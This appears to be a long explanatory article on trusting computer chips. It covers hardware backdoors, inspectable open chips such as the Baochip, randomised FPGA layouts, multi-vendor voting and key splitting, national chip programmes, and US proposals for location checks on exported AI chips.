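Huang, Cross and Tom Mable began a project called Betrusted to put this into practice. They limited the device to text and voice chat, logging in to other services, and storing digital currency. It has no web browser or app store. The keyboard contains only switches and wires, so the owner can check it by holding it up to a light. The screen is black and white because colour screens need a controller chip with millions of transistors. The Betrusted screen's transistors are large enough to see with a cheap USB microscope and too few to make a useful backdoor.

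The processor was harder to inspect, and Huang estimated at the time that developing a way to do so without destroying the chip would take a couple of years and tens of millions of dollars. Huang later developed the much cheaper infrared method, but in the meantime the team built Precursor, a pocket-sized device with a reprogrammable chip instead of an ordinary processor. By March 2024, Huang was using a Precursor every day to manage passwords and logins, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024), but found reprogrammable chips too expensive for most people.

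The cheaper successor is the Baochip-1x, the chip with memory that owners can check using infrared photographs. TSMC makes it, and its main processor descends from the one in Precursor. The circuits of the chip's five RISC-V cores are public.

Some parts of the Baochip are still closed, including the system that carries data between blocks, the USB connection and the voltage regulators. Huang describes these parts as "effectively 'wires'" because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, which an owner can test from outside. But the system that carries data between blocks handles all of it, including keys, and Huang concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a backdoor there.

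The chip also contains an entire closed processor, an Arm core. Huang could not afford to have his own 22 nm chip made, so he put the RISC-V cores in unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was developing around the Arm core. Crossbar paid for the masks. According to *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, Crowd Supply's sales page for a small circuit board with the chip on it, the factory permanently turns off Crossbar's features on chips sold as Baochips. Chipmakers often sell chips with disabled parts, but here the owner has to trust that the Arm core is off, and an infrared photograph is unlikely to show whether it is.

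### A processor that its maker cannot aim at

To protect a processor without inspecting every copy, Peterson and colleagues propose running it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can rewire after buying it. An FPGA contains a grid of small, nearly identical logic cells joined by wires and electronic switches. A file called a bitstream sets what each cell does and which cells connect, so the owner can turn the grid into a working processor by loading the right one.

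Software assigns each cell in an FPGA its job, and can do so partly at random. Peterson and colleagues propose giving every device its own random layout of an open processor design, ideally a design with a mathematical proof of security like seL4's. The FPGA's maker finishes the chip before anyone chooses the layout, so it cannot know which cell will later check a program's permissions.

Suppose an FPGA has 50,000 cells and an attack works only if it alters the one cell that records whether a program has full control of the machine. A fab that tampers with ten cells in every FPGA will alter the right one in about one device in 5,000. To compromise half of all devices, it would have to alter 25,000 cells in each. An inspector with an electron microscope could hardly miss that many, and would need to open only one FPGA, because the fab would have tampered with every device. Peterson and colleagues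 conclude that no feasible change could both compromise most devices and escape notice.

Real layouts are less random than this. Design software keeps connected cells close together, and the FPGA's memory blocks and external pins have fixed positions, so an attacker can narrow the search. The circuit that loads the bitstream is also fixed, and it handles the complete layout each time the device starts. A Trojan there could in principle find the right cell by analysing the bitstream, though it would need far more circuitry than one in an ordinary processor. A Trojan could also copy data passing through the pins without locating any part of the processor. Encrypting data before it leaves the chip would help against that.

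Even with these gaps, the proposal has an advantage over the other defences because it works against the FPGA's designer as well as the fab. An inspector who compares a chip with its layout has to assume that the designer was honest. The owner needs trustworthy software to create the random layout, and programmers have been developing open tools for this and documenting the bitstream format of the FPGA family that Huang chose for Betrusted. Huang expects that owners could notice if a bitstream switched on a previously unknown feature, even without understanding every bit. They can also compare the hashes of bitstreams, which provides part of the check that ordinary hardware lacks.

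Peterson and colleagues estimate that the scheme would make a processor at least ten times slower than an ordinary chip, and they call such a processor "hopelessly unadoptable". In their experience, even a security measure that reduces performance by 3 percent is unlikely to catch on widely. They don't explain how they arrived at the factor of ten, but Huang's projects allow a rough comparison. Huang found that a small RISC-V core ran comfortably at 100 MHz on an FPGA, according to bunniestudios. A core from the same family runs at 350 MHz in the Baochip, about 3.5 times as fast. The slowdown would be far greater for anyone used to a fast desktop processor, because a design that large would not fit on an affordable FPGA.

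Peterson and colleagues also mention an even slower alternative, the blockchain network Ethereum, which can run programs on thousands of computers at once and requires users to trust only that most of the network is honest. They estimate that it is at least ten thousand times slower than the FPGA. The FPGA's own tenfold slowdown hardly matters for a password manager that needs a fraction of a second to unlock.

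### How open chips compare with ordinary ones

Open chips can now compete with ordinary microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and hobby electronics. Crowd Supply compares Dabao, the Baochip's board, with several popular microcontroller boards.

| Board | Main processor | Working memory | Open circuit design | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabao (Baochip-1x) | One core at 350 MHz | 2,048 KB | Mostly | $9.50 |
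| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 | Two cores at 150 MHz | 520 KB | No | $5 to $7 |
| Espressif ESP32-DevKitC | Two cores at 240 MHz | 520 KB | No | $8 to $12 |
| Teensy 4.1 | One core at 600 MHz | 1,024 KB | No | $30 to $35 |

Clock speed is only a rough guide to performance, since some cores do more per cycle than others. Still, a buyer who needs a chip of this size loses little by choosing the open one. Its low price is partly luck, because Crossbar had already paid for the masks. Huang had estimated that getting a similar 22 nm security chip into production would cost more than $20 million. The first sale raised about $37,000, enough for fewer than 4,000 boards at the listed price. If sales like that had to cover an open chip's whole development cost, each chip would cost thousands of dollars.

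The Baochip is far slower than a modern PC. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor that went on sale in 2024 for $649, has 16 cores that run at up to 5.7 GHz. Together they can run up to 260 times as many clock cycles per second as the Baochip's main core. Each can also finish several instructions per cycle, while the Baochip's main core finishes at most one. The Baochip's 2 megabytes of memory could easily hold a few thousand passwords but not one high-resolution X-ray image.

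In 2020 Minnich compared a $1,000 RISC-V board with an ordinary $30 board that was nearly ten times as powerful, and so offered about 300 times the performance for the money. RISC-V boards have since become much faster and cheaper, but most of the fast ones contain closed cores. The main exception is XiangShan, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose developers publish the circuit and aim to match one of Arm's server cores. A chip that fast needs a modern manufacturing process, so its layout is secret and its circuits are too small to inspect in infrared photographs. Buyers in 2026 must therefore choose between a fast chip with an open design and a chip that they can partly inspect at home.

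The inspectable chips are good enough for storing passwords and encryption keys, approving payments, logging in to other computers and exchanging text messages. They would also suit a crisis line like CATALINK, which only has to carry short messages. They can't run a web browser, a hospital database or a large AI model.

They also give limited protection to a larger computer. A hospital could keep the encryption key for its patient records in a Baochip, and a thief who stole the disks couldn't read them. But when a doctor opens a record, the server's main processor has to work with the decrypted text, and a backdoor in that processor could read it. A Chromebook with OpenTitan has the same weakness. The open chip can confirm that the laptop started with the right firmware, but it can't confirm that the main processor has no backdoor.

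Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, accepts this sort of limit in a September 2025 essay, *The Importance of Full-Stack Openness and Verifiability*. He wants people to be able to check the technology they depend on, from the software down to the silicon, particularly in health care, finance and voting. He concedes that maximum openness and security are not realistic for everything, and proposes starting where they matter most. Many of those tasks need little computing power. For example, a small chip can sign a payment in a fraction of a second, so a slow but inspectable device can do it without inconveniencing anyone.

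### Whether openness helps attackers

Some American officials think open hardware will make tampering more common. In *The Next Pandemic Could Be Digital* (2023), Rick Switzer, a State Department official, imagines a 2028 crisis in which a hidden switch in cheap Chinese voltage regulators disables about 40 percent of American cloud computing. He wrote the paper while on sabbatical for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, but it gives only his own views.

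Switzer fears that open designs will turn processors, servers and network equipment into interchangeable goods that buyers get from the cheapest factory, usually in China. Buyers may then be unable to trace a part's origin, and no single company will be responsible for its security. Switzer also argues that secret designs used to be a first line of defence, since attackers did not know how a chip worked.

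The argument for secrecy is weak for instruction sets, because Intel and Arm publish theirs too. It is stronger for circuit designs, because a published design helps a foundry's engineers find the part they want to attack and defeats defences such as split manufacturing and logic locking. Huang explains that under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products, a flaw can count as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find. Banks and governments require these certificates, so companies that sell them security chips have a good reason to keep the designs closed.

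But secrecy also protects any backdoors the designer has added. Secrecy makes sense for an air force that controls who gets its equipment and trusts the company that made it. A foreign hospital that buys the same closed chip cannot tell whether the secrecy is keeping attackers out or hiding tampering.

Switzer's examples have more to do with where parts come from than with openness. A voltage regulator is a simple component, and Chinese factories already make closed ones in large numbers. The paper also describes a flaw in Siemens industrial controllers that the company could not fix with a software update, but the flaw was in a closed product. Switzer's point about responsibility is stronger. An open processor core usually comes without a warranty, whereas Arm takes responsibility for its cores, which is why Crossbar kept the Arm core in its chip. OpenTitan partly avoids this problem because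 lowRISC maintains the design and a named company sells the chip.

Switzer recommends security standards for open hardware, more disclosure by American companies, more research funding, and considering a ban on imports of open hardware from "countries of concern". Such a ban would block Chinese chips with published designs but, unless other rules covered them, still allow closed ones, which are harder for buyers to check.

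In October 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed that Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner also called for action. The three worried that China was using the open instruction set to get around American controls on chip technology. In April 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks, but had to be careful not to harm American companies in international groups working on RISC-V.

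China has a large part in the project. Premier members of the RISC-V Foundation each paid $100,000 to $250,000 a year for a seat on its technical committee, and when ChinaTalk examined the project around 2021, eight of the eleven had their headquarters in China. The foundation had moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who feared political disruption. A powerful member could conceivably try to slip a weakness into the standard, as the NSA appears to have done with Dual_EC_DRBG. But outsiders found that weakness within about a year because they could read the standard.

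ChinaTalk argued against restrictions because Chinese companies already have the published instruction set and a ban might split the project into American and Chinese versions. It also argued that the United States would keep its control over design software with or without a ban, and that only Arm and Intel, which sell competing instruction sets, would clearly benefit from one.

A licence requirement could also make open designs less trustworthy. American engineers could still read XiangShan's circuits, but they might need the Commerce Department's permission to discuss a suspicious one with its designers.

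## Several vendors in several countries as a check

A hospital that can't inspect its processors might still be protected if several companies compete to sell them. People who reject premise 5, that no adequate alternative supply exists, usually make one of two arguments. The commercial argument is that a company caught selling chips with a backdoor would lose customers to its rivals, so it has good reason to refuse when a government asks for one. The technical argument is that buyers can run the same calculation on chips from different makers and compare the answers, so they don't have to trust any single maker.

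### Whether customers punish a backdoor

Suppose a processor maker earns $10 billion a year from foreign customers, and its government asks for a backdoor. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody exposes it, and 30 percent of those customers would then leave for five years, the company can expect to lose $1.5 billion by agreeing. It would probably agree if the government could withhold $5 billion in grants. If the chance of exposure were 50 percent and 80 percent of customers would leave, the expected loss would be $20 billion, and the company would do better to refuse.

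Competition therefore protects buyers when backdoors are likely to be exposed, good substitutes exist and switching is easy. These conditions rarely all hold for chip buyers. Buyers of ready-made chips have little to check them against, and Hasan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 98 percent of the electronic components in defence equipment are ready-made. Many buyers also aren't looking for backdoors. Weber and colleagues quote Wally Rhines, then head of the design software company Mentor, who said that customers "don't seem particularly troubled" by hardware Trojans.

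The Snowden disclosures of 2013 gave foreign customers a strong reason to leave American suppliers, and some did. In the quarter that ended in October 2013, Cisco's orders fell 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. IBM's hardware sales in China fell about 40 percent around the same time. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to Reuters. But both companies also blamed other causes, such as weak emerging economies and Chinese economic reforms. Cisco's worldwide revenue fell only 3 percent that financial year and recovered in the next.

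Intel's revenue rose to a record $55.9 billion in 2014. A foreign buyer who distrusted Cisco could get network equipment from Huawei or Ericsson, but Intel's only large competitor in x86 processors was AMD, which is also American. Anyone who needed to run ordinary Windows software had to choose between Intel and AMD.

A vendor can keep its customers even after a specific scandal. After Hans Bühler went public with his suspicions about Crypto AG in the 1990s, about half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, which had imprisoned Bühler, started buying again almost immediately, according to a CIA history that the Washington Post obtained. Juniper disclosed the tampering with its firewalls in December 2015, and its total revenue rose slightly the following year.

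In May 2023 Chinese regulators announced that products from Micron, the American memory chip maker, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulators published no evidence of a backdoor, and many observers saw the decision as retaliation for American export controls. Switching was fairly easy because Samsung and SK hynix sell similar chips. Micron estimated that the decision put about half of its sales to Chinese customers at risk, or roughly an eighth of its total revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server chips to data centres in China. Its worldwide revenue still reached a record that year because of demand from AI companies.

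Western governments treated Huawei in much the same way. Australia barred it from 5G phone networks in 2018, and in 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. British inspectors had studied Huawei's code for years and found serious defects, which they attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. Phone companies could switch to Ericsson or Nokia, although the British government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, but mainly because it had lost its chip supply from TSMC and sold its cheaper phone brand.

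In both cases governments forced the switch without publicly showing that the vendor had done anything wrong. They acted on the vendor's nationality, as buyers partly did after 2013. That weakens the commercial argument, because foreign customers can't see when a company secretly refuses its government's request, and they may leave anyway. The threat of lost sales does give a country's whole industry a reason to lobby against such requests. In December 2013 eight American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly called for limits on government surveillance, but Intel and AMD were not among them.

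### Comparing answers from different chips

The Boeing 777's main flight computer uses several kinds of processor to do the same calculations and takes a majority vote, so the aircraft keeps flying if one processor fails. Its designers were worried about accidents. Geer, in *A Rubicon*, argues that extra copies help against random failures but make deliberate attacks worse, because every copy has the same weakness. Against an intelligent opponent, the alternatives must work differently and not fail for the same reason.

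The difference shows up clearly in the arithmetic. Suppose a buyer uses processors from three vendors, and each vendor has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. A majority vote is unsafe if two or more are compromised. If the vendors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. Now suppose all three use the same foundry, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone there has compromised all of their chips. The probability becomes

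0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7 percent. Most of the remaining risk now comes from the foundry, and adding vendors barely reduces it. With five vendors, the chance that a majority is compromised would be 0.9 percent if they were independent but 5.8 percent with the shared foundry. It could never fall below 5 percent, however many vendors the buyer added.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger of a wrong answer, since two compromised chips win the vote only if they give the *same* wrong answer. Backdoors from two rival governments probably wouldn't produce matching errors.

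Comparing outputs cannot detect a chip that gives the right answers while leaking secrets. A Trojan could send out an encryption key through tiny changes in power consumption and still produce the same results as the other chips. Adding vendors makes this worse if each processor has a full copy of the secret, because the attacker then needs only one compromised chip. Comparison also fails for random number generators, since three honest generators should all produce different numbers and a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

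| What the attacker needs | One vendor | Three independent vendors | Three vendors with a shared foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough chips to outvote the rest | 10% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| One chip with a full copy of the secret | 10% | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| Every chip, because each holds only part of the secret | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The one-vendor column leaves out the foundry risk, which would raise the 10 percent figure to 14.5 percent. The last row shows why splitting a secret between vendors is much better than copying it to all of them.

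### Systems that compute on untrusted chips

*SAFER PATH*, a 2012 paper by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's defence science agency, combines voting with a way of hiding data from the processors. The researchers grouped 30 small processors into ten banks of three. The processors in a bank run the same program at the same time, and a small trusted circuit lets them read or write memory only if at least two make the same request. A Trojan in one processor therefore can't fetch data on its own or send it out through memory.

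The system also moves the program from bank to bank to limit how much any one processor can access. When it expanded a 128-bit encryption key, it switched banks after every 32 bits, so no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at a time. The voting did not slow the program down, but each switch takes time because the old bank has to save its work and the new one has to load it. The buyer also needs 30 processors to do the work of one.

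The trusted circuit must be free of Trojans. It took up less than half as much of the test chip as one processor, so it would be much easier to inspect, and a mature fab could probably make it. The prototype used 30 identical processors on one FPGA, so it tested the voting but not the independence of the vendors. For real protection, Beaumont and colleagues call for processors from independent designers who use different design software, cell libraries and fabs.

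The same researchers acknowledged a year later that such processors are hard to buy. In *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, they switched to processors with different instruction sets, so a buyer could mix x86 and Arm chips. Each processor runs its own version of the program from its own memory, and the trusted circuit compares only their requests to a shared memory. The faster processors have to wait for the slower ones, and programmers must ensure that every version sends its requests in the same order. Beaumont and colleagues accept lower performance and higher cost, power use and size in exchange for trustworthiness.

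Carmakers may get something similar on a single chip. Georgia Tech's *Heterogeneous Lock-Step Processors* describes a design that keeps processors with different instruction sets in step, partly to defend against hacking. But a single fab would make all the processors, so this is much weaker protection against a dishonest foundry.

Other researchers have tried to guard against Trojans with only one processor. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) runs several differently written versions of a program on the same chip, in the hope that a Trojan will not affect them all the same way. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) adds a checker that looks for signs that a Trojan has made the processor run the wrong program. The checker detected every activation in the tests and needed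 less than 1 percent more circuitry. Neither method would detect a Trojan that quietly leaked a key while the right program ran.

**Splitting a key.** Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, dealt with leaks directly. They built a board with 120 smart-card chips that never puts a whole private key in one place. To make a key, each chip in a group of three picks its own secret number, *x*₁, *x*₂ or *x*₃, and multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by it. The chips share the results, which add up to the public key:

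*x*₁*G* + *x*₂*G* + *x*₃*G* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)*G*

The private key is the sum of the three secret numbers, and no chip ever holds it. To decrypt a message, each chip applies its own number, and combining the results has the same effect as using the whole key. An attacker who controls two of the chips still knows nothing useful.

A compromised chip could wait for the other two results and then choose its own so that the total matched a key the attacker already had. To prevent this, every chip first sends the others a hash of its result, which lets them detect any later change.

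Decryption took about 119 milliseconds and signing about 517, and using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 1 percent to these times. Making a key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each extra chip. With 40 groups of three working at once, the board could decrypt 315 messages a second or sign 77. The buyer has to pay for the extra chips, and if any chip in a group stops working, the whole group stops. Mavroudis and colleagues consider this acceptable because a chip that stops is much easier to find than one that leaks.

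The security estimate assumes that the chips' supply chains are independent. That assumption is more realistic for smart cards than for fast processors, because NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon all have their own fabs. The method protects keys, signatures and random numbers, but it can't run a hospital's database.

Comparison may be most practical for network equipment. Weber and colleagues suggest that a buyer with routers or firewalls from several independent makers could use a small trustworthy device to compare what goes in with what comes out. A router mostly passes data along, so a modified or extra message would be easy to spot.

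### What rival vendors have in common

Buyers can easily overestimate how independent their vendors are. AMD, Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm compete, but they share many suppliers.

| Shared supplier | Who depends on it | Whether it could compromise them all |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | AMD, Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and, for some products, Intel | Yes, through a cell library or a separate change to each layout |
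| Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Nearly every chip designer | In principle, if the software could recognise useful targets |
| Arm | Amazon and Nvidia for server processors, many phone chip designers, and AMD for its security processor | Yes, if the customers used the same altered core |
| ASML | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Probably not, but it could stop their supply |

ASML's monopoly is less worrying than it looks, because its machines print whatever pattern the fab gives them, and it would be hard to make one add a working Trojan without knowing the chip's design. Dependence on design software is harder to avoid. According to heise online's *Consortium recommends "glass chip factory" for Europe*, many large foundries require designers to use certified tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, so a designer who wanted open tools would have to find another foundry.

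Vendors can also be subject to the same government. A hospital that buys both AMD and Intel processors gets different circuits, often from different fabs, but American agencies could approach both companies. If the hospital is worried about those agencies, the second vendor adds very little protection.

The best combination would be processors from countries whose governments distrust each other, such as an Intel processor made in Arizona, a Samsung one made in South Korea and a Huawei one made by SMIC in China. The United States and China are unlikely to cooperate on a backdoor. Giving each processor a full copy of the hospital's secrets would be very unsafe, because any one of the three countries might be able to read them. If the hospital instead split its keys between the processors, all three countries would have to work together to read the secrets. Bans on Huawei and Micron may keep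 out compromised chips, but they also remove some of the most independent ones.

### National chip programmes

Several governments are funding their own chip industries, which could give buyers more independent suppliers. By 2026 the results were modest outside China, and even China still relied on foreign machines.

**Europe.** The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. EU auditors concluded in 2025 that meeting that target would require about four times as much capacity and that progress was far too slow. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposed replacing the law, citing supply shortages and attempts at economic coercion. According to the Commission, the EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones.

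Intel planned to build a large fab in Magdeburg, Germany, but cancelled it in 2025. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026) argues that this proves Europe can't base its security on one foreign company's investment plans. It recommends that Europe keep its chokepoints in the supply chain instead of trying to make everything at home. Chokepoints like ASML might discourage other governments from cutting off Europe's chips, but they don't give a European hospital a processor it can trust.

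Europe's best-known processor project shows how limited this kind of independence can be. The French company SiPearl designed Rhea1 for European supercomputers with EU support, but the chip uses Arm cores and TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

Smaller projects have come closer to full control. *Basilisk* (2024) describes a processor that can run Linux, with an open circuit design created in open software for IHP's open 130 nm process. An IHP-led project called HEP has made a working security chip with open tools. According to RISC-V International, HEP still lacked an open design for permanent memory and an open random number generator, two of the parts that matter most for protecting keys.

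Chinese companies design processors, make them at SMIC and are developing their own design software. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. Officials have published lists of approved processors for government computers, all from Chinese designers, and told agencies to phase out Intel and AMD. China has built the most complete alternative to the American and Taiwanese supply chain, but its fabs remain behind TSMC's because they lack EUV machines.

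**India.** A state-owned fab in Mohali makes a processor for the Indian space agency's rockets in a 180 nm process. Few countries have a chip that their own government both designed and manufactured. This one is far too slow for an ordinary computer, though. The Tata group's much larger fab in Gujarat is meant to make chips in 28 nm and older processes, and it depends on technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry.

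### A factory that anyone could copy

In 2018, Weber and colleagues, most of them at German institutes, proposed a more ambitious plan to open up or control the whole supply chain, including the design software and the computers inside the fab. Accepting that 200 countries can't each have their own fabs, they suggest at least three world centres for every important technology, with rules against collusion between them. Governments could require critical systems to contain parts from several countries, and laboratories could compare chips from different fabs.

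Two of them have since worked out what such a fab might look like. *The Transparent Reference Fab* (Herfurth, Weber and Reith, 2025) proposes a publicly owned 65 nm fab in Europe that would publish its process design kit, its list of machines and the exact settings for each step. Other regions could then copy it. Intel's first Core 2 Duo processors, from 2006, used a 65 nm process, so such a fab could in principle make a chip good enough for a simple PC.

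They estimate that the fab would cost €600 million to €800 million and make 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years of production, the capital cost is roughly €1,000 to €2,700 per wafer. Their estimate of running costs is less convincing. They arrive at €50 million to €80 million a year by multiplying $70 a wafer by 100,000 to 200,000 wafers, but the product is only $7 million to $14 million. The HEP partners, who have a similar plan, expect a 65 nm fab using larger wafers to cost a few billion euros, heise online reported.

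Herfurth and colleagues admit that the fab could not compete with commercial foundries on price, and that the plan might never be more than slides without an institution to lead it. They also don't know who would copy it.

If two fabs in different countries made the same published layout with the same process, a laboratory could use each fab's chips as reference chips for the other's, which would solve one of the hardest problems in chip inspection. Tampering at one fab would show up as a difference, provided it was visible under the laboratory's microscope. A backdoor in the shared layout or cell library would appear in both fabs' chips, so comparing them would not reveal it, and outsiders would also have to check the published files.

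### Whether a national champion only changes who can coerce

If Germany owns a chipmaker, it can give the company orders without needing other leverage. Critics can fairly object that national chip programmes don't remove the risk of a state backdoor, but only change which state it would belong to. Herfurth and colleagues present public ownership as a source of trust, but West Germany's intelligence service secretly part-owned Crypto AG for more than two decades.

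Weber and colleagues reply that local workers can be held responsible for breaking national law, even if an official asked them to. They concede that this doesn't prevent bribery or blackmail. The argument also fails if the official's request is legal, as a British technical capability notice may be.

Still, the change matters a lot to some buyers. The German government would be safer with German chips than with foreign ones, because it has no reason to spy on itself. A German hospital might be safer too, since German courts can already order it to hand over records, while a foreign agency could not easily do so openly. A journalist investigating the German government could be worse off.

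A national champion is more useful as a check when it adds to the choice of chips than when it replaces foreign ones. China's approved lists protect its ministries from American agencies but take away foreign processors that officials might want to compare with domestic ones. A buyer in Brazil, which has no leading-edge fab of its own, gains from every new supplier that isn't under the same government as the others. The buyer could split its keys between Chinese, American and European chips, as long as the governments involved kept allowing their companies to sell to it.

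## AI chips: location checks, kill switches and hardware that rival states could both trust

Buyers of AI chips can do little to spread risk between vendors. Nvidia dominates the market, and TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and those of most of its competitors. Governments also press chipmakers more openly over AI chips than over any other kind. American lawmakers want exported AI chips to reveal their location, and Chinese officials suspect that Nvidia's chips can already do that and more. If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI, each would have to rely on chips that the other might have tampered with.

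### China's suspicions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip that the Trump administration had just let the company sell to China again. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts in saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

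Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within days in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia's processors run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, and Reber argued that a hidden control built for a friendly government would also help hackers. His main example was the Clipper chip of the 1990s, in which outsiders soon found flaws.

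Like IBM's in 2014, a flat denial such as this has some value, because Nvidia would suffer badly if somebody proved it false. But China had no good way to check it. The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, a chip so large that one electron microscope would need years to photograph it, and Nvidia keeps the layout secret. A kill switch also doesn't have to be in the circuit, since Nvidia signs its chips' firmware and could probably add one in an update, if the owner installed it.

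China's accusation is also weak evidence. The government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials were soon pressing them to avoid the H20, according to Windows Central. Suspicion was enough to threaten H20 sales, as it had been with Micron's memory chips two years earlier.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Buyers in China already knew to look for the trackers and remove them, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips as that headline says, so officials needed access to the crates but not TSMC's help.

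### From a plan for remote shutdown to the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a bill on chip smuggling that would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules on location verification, according to Reuters. The plan also included disabling smuggled chips remotely, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, so the idea of an American kill switch did not come from Chinese regulators.

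Later that month Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The original text, published by Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It also directed officials to study stronger measures. These included checking what work a chip was doing, slowing it down or fitting it with a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the bill's approach.

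The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day, but CongressDocket's copy of the official action line lists a 42–0 vote. Both can be right because, according to Govly, the committee postponed its recorded votes until later in the meeting.

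Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July they tried to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to it, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's was stalled, according to MeriTalk.

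On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators needed no other approval after his. In early December the final text was still to come, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

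### What the bill requires and what it leaves open

The detailed public text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered on 28 June. It gives the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every AI chip exported for use in a data centre would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

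That phrase covers much more than circuits. The department could accept regular on-site audits, sworn statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips, location checks over the internet, or any other method it found convincing. A visiting inspector with a list of serial numbers might therefore satisfy the law without any change to the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare before the inspector arrived.

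The duties fall on Nvidia and AMD but not on TSMC, because the text exempts any company that makes AI chips without designing them. It also exempts ordinary processors and every chip inside the United States. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That register might include a German hospital with its own AI server, but not an American hospital with the same server. This is a good example of Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect", although here the law that creates it is public.

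The bill would not ban kill switches, though some of its supporters believe it would. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it relies on says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in approved places). A ban would have to state that the Secretary *may not* require one. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

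The difference could matter later because the text leaves the Secretary's other powers over exports untouched. It also calls for yearly reviews, starting within two years, of whether the mechanisms need strengthening, and lets the Secretary require the stronger versions. In those reviews the Secretary must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and security. This constrains the Secretary but still leaves the judgement to the same official.

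### How a location check works

In a ping-based check, a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply beforehand because the number is unpredictable.

The signal has to cover the distance twice, and it can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server is therefore at most

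*d* = 300*t* / 2 = 150*t* km

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It is probably within 1,000 km, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

Many of Malaysia's AI chips are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A chip that responds in 10 milliseconds therefore isn't in Shenzhen. Routing the traffic through other computers would only slow the response.

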